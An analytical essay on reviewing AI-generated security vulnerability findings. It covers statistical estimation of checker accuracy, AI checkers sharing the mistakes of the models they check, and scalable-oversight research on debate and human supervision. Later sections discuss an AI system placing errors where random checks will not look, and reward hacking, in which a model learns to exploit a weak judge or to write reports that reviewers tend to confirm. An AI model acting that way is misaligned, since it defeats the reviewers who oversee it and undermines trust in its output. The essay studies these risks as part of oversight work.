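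MDASH can use a large model for the hardest reasoning, smaller models for much of the debating, and a second large model as an "independent counterpoint". Microsoft treats a finding as more credible if the debater can't refute it. How much more credible it is depends on how often the debater fails to refute false findings.

The models may be less independent than this design suggests. In July, Microsoft introduced MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, its first security model trained in-house, and Axios' *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (2026) reports that it does roughly 95% of MDASH's work. GPT-5.4 handles the heavier tasks. If the Microsoft model does most of both the auditing and the debating, it is checking many of its own findings. The remaining 5% could still include the most important debates.

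### The pilot with six projects

In the GitHub and Microsoft pilot that Wolf and Cochran describe, people reviewed the AI's findings. *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, describes the process. A Microsoft security model scanned six open-source projects: AutoGPT, Caddy, Express, FastMCP, ImageMagick and Netty. GitHub's security team removed duplicates. Seven Microsoft researchers then checked findings by hand, confirming that each problem was real and working out a fix before sending a private report to the maintainers.

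Thousands of raw findings led to 99 reports, so at least 95% of the findings never reached a maintainer as a separate report. Checking by hand took about two days per project, or twelve days in all. Even if all seven researchers had worked eight hours on each of those days, they would have had only about 20 minutes per finding for 2,000 findings. So the earlier steps must have removed most of the findings, unless the researchers rejected many at a glance.

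By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the 99 flaws and released 14 of the fixes. The 55 fixes are good evidence that the reports were useful. Patches in Anthropic's programme count only once they are released, so it is fairer to compare the 14% of the pilot's flaws with a released fix to the 12% of Anthropic's reports that had led to a patch by 2 November. This comparison can't show whether hand-checked fixes speed up patching, because the two groups of projects differ and the reports had been waiting for different lengths of time.

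A fix helps because maintainers' time is limited. An ImageMagick maintainer told the organisers that reading and understanding an ordinary security report takes 30 minutes to an hour before work on a fix can begin. A Netty maintainer said that finding vulnerabilities was no longer the bottleneck, and that fixing them depended entirely on the limited time maintainers had.

The fixes can't show how many real flaws are among the thousands of findings that never became reports.

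### The same checker as a filter and as a measurement

A filter's verdicts differ from an estimate based on them. Suppose an AI checker reads all 31,590 unreviewed findings and passes 80% of them as real. Reviewers then draw 500 of the 31,590 at random, including some the checker rejected, and judge each one without seeing the checker's verdict.

| | People: real | People: false | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
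| Checker passes | 360 | 40 | 400 |
| Checker rejects | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| Total | 370 | 130 | 500 |

As a filter, the checker would send 25,272 findings to reviewers and discard 6,318. Precision would rise from 74% to 90%, and the firms would save about 234 days of reviewing at their recent pace. But 10% of the 100 discards sampled were real flaws, which implies about 630 among all the discards. Because the sample is small, the number could plausibly be from about 300 to 1,100.

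The checker overestimates the share of correct findings by six percentage points, because it passes 80% of the sample and people confirm only 74%. Measuring this error doesn't require discarding any findings. The checker's individual verdicts can be wrong quite often without making the estimate unreliable, as long as people measure the average error.

If reviewers had looked only at findings that the checker passed, they would have found 40 mistakes in 400 and missed the ten real flaws it rejected. They would have concluded that the checker overstated the precision of those findings by ten percentage points, but they could not have estimated the precision of the whole queue.

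### Prediction-powered inference

Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023) developed this kind of correction in *Prediction-Powered Inference*. They wanted to use a model's predictions for a large dataset when people had measured only a small part of it, for example to estimate deforestation in the Amazon from satellite images. For a queue of findings, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j \in \text{sample}} (y_j - f_j)$$

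Here $f_i$ is 1 if the checker passes finding $i$ and 0 if it rejects it, and $y_j$ is the human verdict on finding $j$ in the sample. The first term, 80%, is the share of all $N$ findings that the checker passes. The second, −6 percentage points, is the average of the human verdict minus the checker's verdict on the $n$ findings that people checked. Their sum is 74%, or about 23,400 real findings.

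The human verdicts alone also give 74%, so the benefit of adding the checker is a smaller margin of error. If the sample had happened to include too many real findings, the human average would have been too high. But the checker would probably have passed more of that sample too, so the gap between the human and checker averages would have changed much less.

The 95% margin depends on how much the gap varies from finding to finding:

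$$\text{margin} = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{D - g^2}{n}}$$

Here $D$ is the share of findings on which the checker and the reviewer disagree, and $g$ is the average gap. If they disagree on 50 of the 500 findings and the gap is six points, the margin is 2.7 points. With human verdicts alone, the margin would be 3.8 points, and reviewers would need about 1,000 checks to reduce it to 2.7. Using the checker therefore saves about 500 reviews, or two and a half weeks of the firms' time.

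A less accurate checker can make the estimate worse. The next table keeps the 80% and 74% averages fixed but changes how often the checker and the reviewers disagree.

| Disagreement | Margin from 500 checks plus the AI | Human checks needed alone for the same margin |
|---|---|---|
| 6% | ±2.1 points | about 1,700 |
| 10% | ±2.7 points | about 1,000 |
| 20% | ±3.9 points | about 490 |
| 30% | ±4.8 points | about 325 |

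In this example, the break-even disagreement rate is just under 20%. Above that rate, a programme would do better to ignore the checker.

*PPI++* (Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic, 2023) avoids most of this loss by using the data to set the checker's weight. If the checker's verdicts are nearly useless, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate approaches the human average. In the last row of the table, the best weight is about 0.18, and the margin returns to 3.8 points.

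With very few checks, even this version can give a worse estimate than the human checks alone, because the weight itself is an estimate. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025) showed in *No Free Lunch* that, for normally distributed data, the method helps only if the correlation between AI and human verdicts is at least $1/\sqrt{n-2}$, where $n$ is the number of human checks. That minimum is 0.04 with 500 checks and 0.24 with 20. These numbers are only a rough guide here, because verdicts of real or false aren't normally distributed, but a programme with 20 human checks should probably just average the human verdicts.

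The method also treats the human verdicts as correct. If reviewers confirm too many false findings, so will the estimate.

### Correcting with known error rates

Other researchers correct an AI judge's results using its detection and false-alarm rates, with the same Rogan–Gladen formula that corrects for reviewers' errors. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add a confidence interval that allows for uncertainty in those two rates as well as in the judge's results. They also give a method for deciding how many human-labelled cases to use to measure each rate.

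The two corrections fail in different circumstances. In the example, the checker passes 97.3% of real findings and 30.8% of false ones. Suppose Anthropic runs it on a new set of projects where only 40% of the findings are real, and these rates stay the same. The checker would pass 57% of the findings. Rogan–Gladen would correct that to 40%, but prediction-powered inference would give 51% if it subtracted the old six-point gap. That gap depends on the mix of real and false findings, so prediction-powered inference needs a fresh random sample of findings from each new set of projects.

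The Rogan–Gladen correction is valid only if the checker's old error rates still hold, and they may not on unfamiliar software. As with human reviewers, it also becomes unreliable when the checker barely distinguishes real findings from false ones. Prediction-powered inference would still return the average of the human sample even if the checker gave every finding the same verdict.

For a queue like Anthropic's, a fresh sample seems the better choice because the firms could check 500 findings chosen at random, and nobody has published error rates for an AI checker on these findings.

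### When the checker shares the finder's mistakes

Two approvals are strong evidence only if the second checker would have caught the first one's mistakes. If the finder wrongly assumes that strangers can edit a configuration file, another copy of the same model may make the same mistake.

Suppose 1,000 findings include 800 real ones and 200 false ones. An independent checker passes 95% of the real findings and 10% of the false ones, so 760 real and 20 false findings get through, and precision rises from 80% to 97%. Now suppose half of the false findings rest on a mistake the checker also makes. It passes all 100 of those and 10% of the other 100, so 110 false findings get through and precision rises only to 87%.

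Adding a second checker with the same blind spot hardly helps. The last column of the table assumes that a finding must pass both checkers and that their mistakes outside the shared blind spot are independent.

| False findings that rest on a shared mistake | Precision after one check | Precision after two checks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 99.7% |
| A quarter | 92.1% | 93.3% |
| Half | 87.4% | 87.7% |
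| All | 79.2% | 78.3% |

In every row, the second check also rejects another 38 real findings. In the bottom row, the checks only do harm.

Measurements suggest that shared mistakes are common. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared more than 350 models on two leaderboards and a résumé-screening task. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If each question had three equally tempting wrong answers, models that erred independently would match a third of the time. Wrong answers are seldom equally tempting, so part of the overlap may come from the questions themselves, but whatever the cause, a checker that makes the same mistake as the model it is checking won't catch it.

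Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. It also found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

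Both papers studied models much weaker than Mythos Preview, and neither measured mistakes about vulnerabilities. They still make it doubtful that Anthropic could solve the problem just by using another company's model to check the findings.

Anthropic could cheaply test whether another company's model would be useful as a second checker. By November, the firms had rejected 367 findings. If all of these had first passed the final check, most of them are mistakes that the finder and the checker both made. Anthropic could mix them with confirmed findings and run the other company's model on the whole set. If that model passed 300 of the 367, it would add little, but if it passed only 40, it would be very useful.

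A crash caught by AddressSanitizer is more independent evidence than another model's approval, because the tool doesn't rely on a model's reading of the code. But the tool can't correct a mistake that the finder and checker share about what counts as a vulnerability. A checker using the finder's definition would have accepted all 36 ordinary bugs in curl's November batch as vulnerabilities.

An AI checker that makes the same mistakes as the AI that produced the findings will approve too many of them. This does less damage when the checker is used to estimate how many findings are true than when it is used to filter out false ones. An estimate can be corrected, because a random sample checked by people shows how often the checker wrongly approves a finding, and the correction removes the resulting error on average. A filter has no such correction, so the false findings it approves are kept.

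### When to refer a finding to a person

The simplest rule is to accept the AI's judgment when its confidence is high and have a person decide when its confidence is low. The threshold is hard to set because models are often overconfident.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2025) describes a method for deciding when to accept an AI judge's verdict. The method estimates the judge's confidence by prompting it to imitate several human annotators and measuring how far the imitations agree. It then uses a small set of human-labelled cases to choose a confidence threshold above which the judge will, with high probability, agree with people at least as often as the user requires. Cases below the threshold go to a stronger model, and if no model's confidence is high enough, the method leaves the case undecided. On one set of comparisons between chatbot answers, the method guaranteed more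 than 80% agreement with people while deciding almost 80% of the cases.

That guarantee covers the average accepted case, so a checker used for triage could meet it while being confidently wrong about one rare and dangerous kind of flaw. The guarantee also holds only for findings similar to those in the labelled set.

Under another rule, a person reviews a finding when two models disagree about it. This works well when the models make independent mistakes. In the 1,000-finding example, an independent checker would dispute 180 of the 200 false findings, but one that shared half of the finder's mistakes would dispute only 90. No person would review the other 110, so agreement between similar models is a poor reason to skip review.

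Neither rule depends on what a mistake would cost. If a review costs $500 and a missed serious flaw causes $50,000 of damage, a person should review any finding with more than a 1% chance of being a serious flaw that would otherwise be missed. A checker that gives a finding a 98% chance of being harmless should therefore still refer it to a person. In the filter example, 10% of the discards were real. If more than a tenth of those were serious, reviewing every discard would be worth the money.

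The firms don't have time for that, so they would have to start with the findings where a mistake is most likely and would do the most harm, much as Koomullil's review policy did with grant descriptions.

These reviews can also help estimate precision if the programme records how likely each finding was to be chosen. The method in *Active Statistical Inference* (Zrnic and Candès, 2024) is more likely to send people the cases where the AI is least certain, then divides each gap between the human and AI verdicts by that case's chance of selection. The estimate is still correct on average, and usually has a smaller margin of error than one from the same number of purely random checks.

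Findings that the checker confidently rejects still need some chance of review, because a shared blind spot would lead the checker to reject real flaws. If the firms used three of their 27 daily reviews for findings drawn at random from the whole backlog, they would complete the 500 checks in the example in about five and a half months.

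## Does successful triage show that oversight can scale?

If a few experts can vouch for tens of thousands of security findings by checking some of them, perhaps people can supervise other AI work in the same way. The argument has three premises:

1. Experts can judge each finding correctly.
2. The findings they check represent the rest.
3. Errors do not gather where the checks will miss them.

Therefore, spot checks justify trust in the whole output.

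The conclusion follows if "trust" means expecting the unchecked findings to be about as accurate as the checked ones. In Anthropic's programme, experts can determine whether most findings are correct, and random sampling could make the checked findings representative of the rest. In a lot of other AI work, experts can't determine whether individual items are correct, so no sampling method will help.

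### Work that experts can't settle item by item

Vulnerability findings are unusually easy to judge. Each one points to a place in the code and often comes with a proof of concept that a reviewer can run. Experts still disagree about whether a flaw matters, but they can usually agree on what the code does.

Even in security, the opposite claim, that a program has no vulnerabilities, is much harder to judge. If an AI system reports this, a single exploit would refute it, but a reviewer who fails to find one has not confirmed it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) lists open-ended research, summaries of long documents and value judgements among the tasks that have no answer key. An expert could study an AI system's research plan for a week without learning whether it would work.

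Several experiments have tested whether people can supervise AI systems that outperform them. Bowman and colleagues ran an early one in 2022, using a design called sandwiching, in which the AI model is better at a task than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to get good answers out of the model without expert help, and experts then judge the results. Bowman and colleagues simplified the design by using an answer key instead of expert judges. One group answered specialist exam questions, and another answered questions about long stories, with five minutes for each.

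In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) gave 192 people four questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each question had two possible answers, and the researchers chose the questions so that the model was right on exactly three of each person's four. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) compared more than 420 people with the model GPT-5-mini on a wider range of tasks. On the questions where the model was least confident, the researchers showed people its two most likely answers, each with a brief explanation.

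| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam questions, 2022 | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| Timed reading, 2022 | 49% | 67% | 77% |
| Law, medicine and Lojban, 2025 | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| Questions where the AI was least confident, 2026 | 28% | 38% | 38% |

The 2022 results were encouraging, but they came from only four participants per task, after the researchers excluded one person from each group who had beaten the model without help. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a real supervisor can't do. Even with this feedback, combining their votes gave near-certainty on 84 of the exam answers, and 19% of those were wrong.

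Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the 2022 exam data and found that participants were less likely to be right when they had gone beyond a single exchange with the model. They suspect that part of the gain came from participants answering a question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepting the model's. That strategy stops helping once the model can answer every question its supervisors can. In Recchia and colleagues' own experiment, people would have done better to accept all of the model's answers, because they ended up right on 72 of the 192 questions it had got wrong but wrong on about 100 of the 576 it had got right.

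Xu and colleagues also tried choosing between the human and AI answers according to how confident each side was. This raised accuracy from 68.9% for the AI alone to only 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect choices would have added only about nine points. Showing people the model's suggestions raised their accuracy by 17 points where the model was right. Where the model was wrong, which is where oversight is needed, the gain was only five points and could have been chance.

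Most of these participants were members of the public, so a defender of triage can fairly object that professional reviewers would do better. Evidence from code review partly supports this. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared AI critics with paid contractors who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each task. The AI critics caught far more of the bugs that contractors had deliberately inserted, but they also reported some that didn't exist. Contractors who edited an AI critique caught about as many real bugs as the AI alone and reported fewer false ones.

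*AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) reports another good result, this time in legal work. An AI assistant made people faster and more accurate at checking the requirements for a default judgment, a ruling against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. The researchers suggest looking for other tasks in which people can verify an answer faster than they could produce one. Vulnerability triage is such a task, which is a good reason to expect oversight to work better there than it does in general.

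### Can AI systems make hard work easier to judge?

In debate, two AI systems argue for different answers and a judge decides between them. Researchers hope that a judge who could not have worked out the answer can still tell which side has the better case.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran experiments with 507 people to test whether reading a debate between AIs helps people judge which statement is true. The debates concerned little-known scientific and technical developments. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one. About half of the judges started with a mistaken belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Accuracy did not improve when a single AI adviser argued for one answer.

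Debate corrected some mistaken beliefs, but 57.6% is still a poor score on a question with two possible answers. Pooling several judges' votes, weighted by confidence, raised the score to 65.3%. AI judges were less consistent. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could have been chance.

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, offer an explanation for such mixed results. They had weaker AI models judge stronger models' answers to coding and logic problems, with another AI as critic. The critic helped in three of five pairings. In those three, it was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tested the critic's claims instead of just summarizing them. In the other two, judges checked much less themselves once a critic had given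 its opinion. A single critique worked about as well as a full debate.

This is encouraging for triage because the firms' job is to reproduce a flaw rather than judge whether the report sounds convincing, but it is less encouraging for work that nobody can reproduce.

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026), the weakest AI judges did better when the two advisers worked through their disagreement together than when they debated, while stronger judges did slightly better with debate. Critics can also help systems stronger than themselves. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026), critiques from a weaker model raised a stronger model's score on one test from 71.67% to 75%.

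Another approach is to split a hard question into parts that people can judge separately. Xu and colleagues found that this raised people's accuracy by 25 points on questions about long stories, but did not improve it on three tests of spotting deception. They suspect that the parts dealt with what a conversation was about rather than whether anyone in it was deceptive.

All of these methods may weaken as the gap between supervisor and system grows. In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) modelled chains of oversight, in which a trusted AI system supervises a somewhat stronger one, which supervises a stronger one in turn. They measured ability on the Elo scale used in chess, where a player rated 400 points below an opponent is expected to win about one game in 11. When the first supervisor was rated 400 points below the final system, the whole chain had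 an estimated 52% chance of succeeding for debate and between 9% and 14% for three other games. These estimates fell further for stronger systems.

Those percentages come from games between AI models, so they can't be applied to people running a proof of concept. One hopeful result from the debate game is that more capable judges did better, while more capable debaters were no harder to judge.

### From one queue to other work

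Even a perfectly representative sample measures accuracy only on the set it came from. In Xu and colleagues' tests, GPT-5-mini correctly answered 98% of one set of factual questions, but only 19% of the questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic problems. Checking a random sample of its answers to the factual questions would not have revealed its low accuracy on the harder ones.

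Similarly, we can infer little about an AI system's legal advice from the firms' 94.2%. A new model also produces new findings, with their own error rate.

The best reply is that the method can be applied to other work, even though the error rate found in triage cannot. Anyone with a fixed set of AI outputs and a competent reviewer can check a random sample and estimate the error rate. Triage is therefore useful practice for supervising other work, provided that competent reviewers exist for it.

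### Errors that gather where nobody looks

Sampling often relies on the assumption that errors are accidental. If an AI system, or a person using it, could predict which findings reviewers would check, the errors might end up in the findings they don't check. The false findings that curl's team has described look like ordinary mistakes, such as reporting behaviour that the documentation already covers, but it would be better not to depend on errors being accidental.

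Random selection removes the need for this assumption if the draw happens after the output is fixed and nobody can predict it. Suppose that $K$ of $N$ findings are false. Each has a chance of $n/N$ of being in a random sample of $n$, so the average number of false findings in the sample is

$$n \times \frac{K}{N}$$

wherever the false findings are. If 3,000 of 30,000 findings are false, 500 random checks will turn up about 50 of them, whether they are scattered through the queue or all have low severity ratings. Worst-first review might turn up none.

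Reviewers still have to recognise the errors they draw, which is harder if someone has designed an error to look correct.

A low error rate doesn't rule out a single grave error, which a random sample would probably miss. The average error rate is a reasonable guide to harm when errors are accidental, but a poor one when they are deliberate, because one error may be enough to do all the intended damage.

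Errors in triage are fairly tolerable because a false finding usually only wastes a maintainer's time, though a bad patch could do more harm. Even rare disastrous errors are much less acceptable when an AI system acts on its own conclusions without a maintainer reviewing them first.

### Checks as a deterrent

Checks can discourage errors as well as measure them. Game theorists study this with inspection games, in which an inspector decides how often to check and another party, such as a taxpayer or a supplier, decides whether to cheat. Suppose that cheating gains $g$ if nobody checks and costs $L$ if somebody does. Cheating doesn't pay when the chance of a check, $q$, is high enough:

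$$q > \frac{g}{g+L}$$

If the penalty for cheating is nine times the gain, a 10% chance of a check is enough to deter it. Findings that are checked less often need a larger penalty. By May, reviewers had checked 28.2% of the findings that Claude rated critical or high and 0.9% of the rest. At those rates, the penalty would have to be more than about 2.5 times the gain to deter cheating on a critical or high finding, and more than about 110 times the gain on a lower-rated one. Giving every finding a reasonable chance of review would narrow that gap.

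The inspector is also tempted to cut back, because checking looks like a waste of money when nobody cheats. But if the inspector checks less, cheating becomes worthwhile again. In the standard version of the game, the two sides settle where a check costs as much as the damage it is expected to prevent. If a check costs $500 and a missed violation causes $50,000 of damage, 1% of items will be violations. An inspector can do better by committing in advance to a rate of checking and keeping to it even when the checks find nothing.

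It's unclear how far this applies to AI models. A supplier fears losing a contract, but it's hard to say what would deter a model, or whether any penalty would. *The Oversight Game* (2025) models the human and the AI system as players in a game and proves that, under certain conditions, keeping oversight to a minimum can be compatible with safety. Even if random checks don't deter a model, they still measure the error rate.

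Errors can also gather where checking is weak even when no one intends them to. Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems, rewarding it when a weaker AI judge accepted its answers. As training went on, the judge's approval rose while the share of correct answers fell. This is reward hacking, in which a model learns to exploit the mistakes of whatever scores it.

Adding a critic that argued against each solution kept the judge reliable for much longer. The model's best accuracy was 74.7% with the critic and 72.6% without it, compared with 77.3% when the researchers trained it on the correct answers. But the critic needed a word limit. Without one, it soon won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favour longer arguments.

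If a company trained its model on reviewers' triage verdicts, the model might learn to write reports that reviewers are more likely to confirm. The share of findings confirmed would then rise even if the findings were no better.

### What a hash commitment proves

Random selection convinces outsiders only if they know the company did not change the findings after the draw. Hash commitments can help. For each entry in its public ledger, Anthropic puts the details of a finding into a document and computes the document's hash with a public formula, SHA-3-512. It publishes the hash immediately and the document later.

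The document Anthropic hashes includes the project, the location and description of the flaw, the steps to reproduce it, and the severity ratings known at the time. Nobody can feasibly work out the document from its hash, so publishing the hash doesn't reveal an unpatched flaw to attackers. Nobody can feasibly produce a second document with the same hash either, so Anthropic can't rewrite the finding afterwards without changing the hash. When the document is released, anyone can compute its hash and compare it with the published one.

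A commitment doesn't show that a finding is true, because a false report has a hash too. Carlini and colleagues point out that, judging from the hashes alone, the committed files "could be empty". Once Anthropic publishes the document, people can test the claim as usual.

The "date committed" on Anthropic's dashboard comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day it computed or published the hash. An outsider who wants firm evidence of timing needs a copy of the ledger saved at the time. And because a document may contain both Claude's severity rating and the firm's, its hash doesn't prove that Claude's rating came first.

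The largest gap is the findings missing from the ledger, which has 7,349 entries compared with 37,966 findings in total. A commitment stops Anthropic from changing a finding on the ledger, but it can't show what happened to findings that were never added.

Anthropic could close much of this gap by publishing a hash for every unreviewed finding, then using a later public lottery draw to choose 500 for review. Outsiders could confirm that nobody had picked the sample by hand or replaced an embarrassing finding after the draw. They would still have to trust the firms' verdicts until Anthropic could safely publish the details.

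### The pressure to check less

In April, contractors were validating every report by hand before Anthropic sent it, and Carlini and colleagues promised that the company would announce any relaxation of human review in advance.

By 22 May, Anthropic had sent maintainers 1,129 reports without further assessment, including 175 that Mythos Preview had rated critical or high. Anthropic said in its May update that maintainers had asked for them. By 2 November, the total had risen to 3,225. The dashboard now lists maintainers' requests as only one of the reasons for skipping the check, and it doesn't show how many reports were sent for that reason. It also includes a warning that these reports may contain false positives.

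The firms' share of reports grew between May and November, as unchecked reports fell from about 71% of the total to 63%. The figures therefore don't show a steady move away from human review, but most reports were already bypassing the firms within seven weeks of the April post.

There is a good case for sending some findings directly, because a well-staffed project may prefer an unchecked report today to a checked one next year. At their recent pace, the firms would have needed about four months to review all 3,225 findings.

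Skipping the firms' review moves the work to the maintainers, though. The ImageMagick maintainer in GitHub and Microsoft's pilot estimated that reading and understanding a report takes 30 minutes to an hour. At that rate, 3,225 reports would take about 1,600 to 3,200 hours before anyone starts on a fix. If a maintainer has no time to do this, the software's users bear the risk.

Consent only partly answers this objection. Maintainers who ask for unchecked findings have agreed to check them, but their alternative may be to wait while an attacker with a similar model finds the same flaws. Maintainers who did not ask have not agreed to do this work. Anthropic has partnered with Alpha-Omega, an OpenSSF project, to help maintainers process and triage reports, which could shift some of the burden back to the company that creates the work.

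Handing the checks to another AI system would not settle who is responsible for them. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) argues that someone must then verify that system's work, and that the chain has to end with a person whose time is limited. It adds that greater accuracy can make checking more expensive because people tend to miss rare errors, and cites Bastani and Cachon's finding that the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises as AI becomes more accurate.

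The direct reports could provide some of the missing evidence about findings that no firm has reviewed. Maintainers have presumably accepted some of the 3,225 and rejected others, but the dashboard counts only their replies and patches. If Anthropic also published the rejections and explained how it chose which findings to send directly, outsiders could compare the maintainers' verdicts with the firms' 94.2%.
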